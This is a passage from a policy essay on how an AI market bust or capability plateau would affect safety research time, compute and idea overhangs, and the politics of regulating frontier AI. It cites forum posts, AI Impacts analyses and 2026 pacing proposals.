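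Companies can also slow down a little on their own. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a new model every four months, a 14-day wait makes each cycle at most 12% longer, and a 90-day wait at most 75% longer. The real effect would be smaller because the company can keep using its older models during the wait.

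Growth can be uneven even without a pause. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis, takes its title from the jump made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The jump did not carry over to Claude Opus 4.7, which was about one point above the company's old trend. That trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was only about four weeks ahead of it.

### A plateau with dangerous models already in use

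If the best models stopped improving, safety researchers would have more time than under any other pattern. Their results would also stay relevant longer, because next year's models would be much like the ones they had tested.

Misuse could still grow. Criminals would learn what existing models can do, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Running costs might keep falling too. If each unit of computing continued to support 1.8 times as many AI agents each year, the same chips could run almost six times as many after three years.

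Defenders would have time to catch up, however. Suppose the best model can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used program, and the program's maintainers fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After one year 282 are left, and after two years 80. If every six months brought a better model that could find another 1,000 flaws, the number of unfixed flaws would eventually swing between about 1,100 and 2,100 instead of falling towards zero.

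Real programs also gain new flaws as people add code, and some users never install updates. Biological threats are even harder to defend against, because software can often be repaired within days, while a new vaccine takes months or years. If models levelled off just after becoming able to help someone build a biological weapon, that danger would last as long as people had copies of them.

During a plateau, governments would have good reason to keep working on fraud and cyberattacks, since they would see both every day. They might lose interest in the dangers of more capable future models, even though a plateau can end without much notice. If a lack of new ideas caused it, developers would still have the chips to use a new idea when someone came up with it.

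### When the slowdown comes

A slowdown is most useful when models are capable enough for researchers to learn something important from them but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 blog post, similarly argues that time is more valuable close to dangerous levels of capability, when researchers have more powerful models and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with.

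An example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose capability starts at level 0 today and rises one level a year at the boom's pace. Models become really informative at level 2 and could cause a catastrophe at level 3. A bust cuts progress to a third of the boom's pace for three years. Developers then catch up by one level in three months and return to the boom's pace.

| Start of the bust | When a catastrophe becomes possible | Time between levels 2 and 3 |
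|---|---|---|
| No bust | After 3 years | 12 months |
| Now | After 4 years and 3 months | 12 months |
| In one year | After 4 years and 3 months | 3 months |
| In two years | After 5 years | 36 months |

A bust that starts one year from now delays the danger by 15 months but leaves researchers only a quarter as much time to study the most informative models as they would have without a bust. If it starts two years from now, they get three times as much time as they would without one. Nobody knows where the two levels are, so nobody can predict which case a real bust would resemble.

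The bad case depends on developers catching up within months. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a forum post, considers this unlikely.

### Could surplus chips cause a sudden jump?

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or ideas that could produce a sudden jump in capability once someone puts them to use. The argument that a slowdown would create one has three premises:

1. *Chips or ideas pile up while capability grows slowly.*
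2. *Nobody uses them in the meantime.*
3. *Someone then uses them all at once, and capability catches up.*

People usually make this argument against a legal pause on training large models. *Against argument from overhang risk* replies that a pause would also reduce demand for everything else that AI needs. Manufacturers would spend less on new chips and factories, and fewer people would enter the field, so much of the catching up could take as long as the progress would have taken without the pause.

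One reader disagreed and multiplied out the effect of a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times better, give a factor of 64. Better methods give another 64, and developers who double their spending each year add a factor of 8. The same calculation for a three-year bust gives a much smaller number. For the bust, suppose that chip rents fall from $2 to 50 cents an hour, that methods improve as in the earlier example of a developer whose computing halves, and that spending ends up back at its old level:

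| Change over three years | Legal pause, according to the reader | Bust followed by recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 64 times | 4 times |
| Better methods | 64 times | 2.65 times |
| Money for one training run | 8 times | Unchanged |
| Effective computing for that run | About 33,000 times | About 11 times |

The reader's estimate for chips is far too high if a dollar buys only 30% more computing power each year. Over three years, computing power per dollar would then grow by a factor of 2.2 instead of 64, which would lower the total for a pause from 33,000 to about 1,100.

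During the boom, the computing used for leading models has roughly quadrupled each year. If methods also improve threefold a year, as in the earlier example, effective computing grows about 12-fold a year, so the 11-fold gain after a bust equals about one year of progress at the boom's pace. The sudden part of that gain would probably be smaller, because developers would already have used some of the better methods and cheaper chips during the slump.

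Surplus chips also age. If they last about five years, the surplus would be largest early in a slump, when money is short, and might be almost gone by the time investors returned.

Most of the surplus would not stay idle anyway, because owners would rent the chips out cheaply and customers would find new uses for them. Another reply to the post argues that a pause limited to the largest training runs would barely affect chip sales, since people would still want more computing for existing models. That is a better argument for an overhang after a legal limit than after a bust, because manufacturers have less reason to keep making chips if AI companies can't find enough customers to pay for them.

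Chips in use can also create an overhang, because their owners can switch them to another task. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by moving computing from capability research to customers and safety work. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while service to customers rises from 19% to 51%. If the limit on capability research ended, the company could more than triple its computing for that research almost at once. A developer that cut research in a slump to protect service to customers would be in a similar position.

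Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI's abilities by a year. They consider that too little by itself and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

A jump also requires developers to use the extra computing all at once. A law can expire on a particular date, but investors usually return over months or years. A company with plenty of cash might move before investors return, though it would still need electricity and an experienced team. AI Impacts points out that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

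### Looking for an overhang in other technologies

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts describes searching several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused progress and fast growth then brought it back to the old trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began to set records in cars with jet engines. It was then extremely fast for two years but never quite reached the old trend.

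Air forces and airlines had paid to develop jet engines, so the engines kept improving while nobody was breaking speed records. AI has no comparable outside customer to pay for better chips. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objects that AI may be a special case, since computing might be its main bottleneck and will keep getting cheaper whatever happens to frontier models. This objection is more convincing for a short slump, in which chip factories keep running, than for a long one.

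Heninger also suggests that a ban makes a technology seem unpromising, so investors and talented people leave and don't all come back. A financial crash could have the same effect. His search is fairly good evidence that overhangs are rare, but few technologies in his data depend on a single input as heavily as AI depends on computing.

### Ideas that wait for someone to use them

Ideas are easier to accumulate than chips because they don't wear out or use electricity. A researcher can test a new method on a small model, publish it or keep it secret, and wait years for a developer that can afford to use it at full scale.

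Limits on AI could encourage this. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they can monitor AI behaviour better. As Kaplan points out, such a limit would not cover gains from reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) favour such a limit as one measure among several, but warn that developers could find ways around it. Developers could also keep looking for better pre-training methods in small experiments and save the results until the limit was raised.

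A bust might change which ideas researchers pursue. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns to restrict AI companies, suggests this in a discussion of his 2025 forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*. The remaining researchers could follow their own curiosity because investors would no longer demand new products based on language models, and chips would be cheap and plentiful. He expects some would try new designs that need less computing and data. This seems plausible, though many of those researchers would have lost their jobs, and AI companies can afford to try unusual ideas during a boom too.

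Two technologies in Heninger's data show that a plateau can end abruptly when someone finds a missing idea. The capacity of optical fibre stopped improving for a while because the next generation needed three changes that worked only together. When engineers had all three, capacity rose quickly back to its earlier trend. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Heninger doesn't count either case as an overhang, because the pauses came from technical difficulties rather than a ban or a war.

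Using every available chip would not rule out such jumps. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans evolved gradually from chimpanzee-like ancestors, but the effects on the world were sudden. If AI has similar thresholds, steady growth in computing could still produce a sudden change in AI's abilities. The comparison with human evolution can't show whether AI has such thresholds or where they are.

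### Would a crash make strict rules easier to pass?

Ellen thinks a crash would be the best opportunity to restrict AI companies, because their executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. He would rather campaign during a crash than wait for an AI accident, which might kill many people and would come when the technology was more powerful. He wants artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and other groups that already oppose AI companies for different reasons to prepare together.

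One reply is that there probably wouldn't be much anger, because larger companies would buy the failed developers, people would keep using AI, and the main losers would be investors, who are used to failed bets. Ellen answers that many people are already angry about AI for other reasons and that a crash would bring that anger out.

Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects AI progress to survive a crash but safety policy to suffer. People who warn about AI have gained influence by correctly predicting that it would improve faster than most people expected. If investors suddenly lost a lot of money, opponents could present the losses as proof that the warnings were hype, and policymakers would compare old memos with the news. Leicht also expects the crash to help populists who want to punish the technology industry and care little about the dangers of future models. He advises people whose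 reputations depend on very optimistic forecasts to keep quiet for a while.

Ellen and Leicht disagree less than they seem to. Ellen himself predicts that scepticism about AI will peak after a crash and people will ridicule talk of powerful AI. They differ mainly about which rules matter. Ellen would welcome almost any strict limit on AI companies, while Leicht is concerned with policy for the most advanced models.

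Public support for AI regulation doesn't require a crash. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll, taken during a boom, in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The poll doesn't show how many respondents were thinking of catastrophic risks rather than jobs, privacy or children.

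Politicians were slower to respond. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called federal agreement on AI rules almost unimaginable that year, with President Trump fully behind the industry. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) also reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings met resistance in Washington.

By December, after the midterm elections, members of both parties were starting an AI safety caucus in the House of Representatives, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin were calling for a pause. Leicht now expects governments to try to slow AI at some point. However, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) describes the agreement behind this as fragile and changing from week to week.

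None of this had produced a federal law by early December. In a post on X quoted by Newsweek, Republican congressman Thomas Massie disagreed with Amodei and doubted that Congress would ever act against an industry that funds its members. That supports Ellen's idea that rules would be easier to pass once AI companies had less to spend on politics. But the largest technology companies would still be rich after a crash and could keep lobbying.

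There is also evidence for Leicht's fear. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that the real reason OpenAI and Anthropic want to slow down could be their heavy spending rather than safety. Wimbish and Dayen call the reaction to recent warnings a panic and would rather apply existing laws. If critics make this argument while the companies are growing fast, many more people would probably believe it after a crash.

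Past crashes have mostly led to rules about the harm the crash exposed. After the technology crash of 2000 and the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened rules on company accounts but did not regulate the internet. Campaigners are already preparing for a similar response to an AI crash. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Sherer urges policymakers to get ready to refuse to rescue technology companies. An AI crash could therefore bring stricter rules on finance and competition but make it harder to require tests for dangerous abilities.

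How long the warnings stayed discredited would depend on what the models did next. If they kept improving, or caused another incident like the one at Hugging Face, a fall in share prices would soon look like poor evidence that AI was harmless. During a long plateau, people might have no such reason to take the warnings seriously again.

The change in mood would threaten existing rules less because, as Heninger notes, governments find it easier to pass regulations than to repeal them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Supporters would probably find it easier to defend such a law after a crash than to pass one then.
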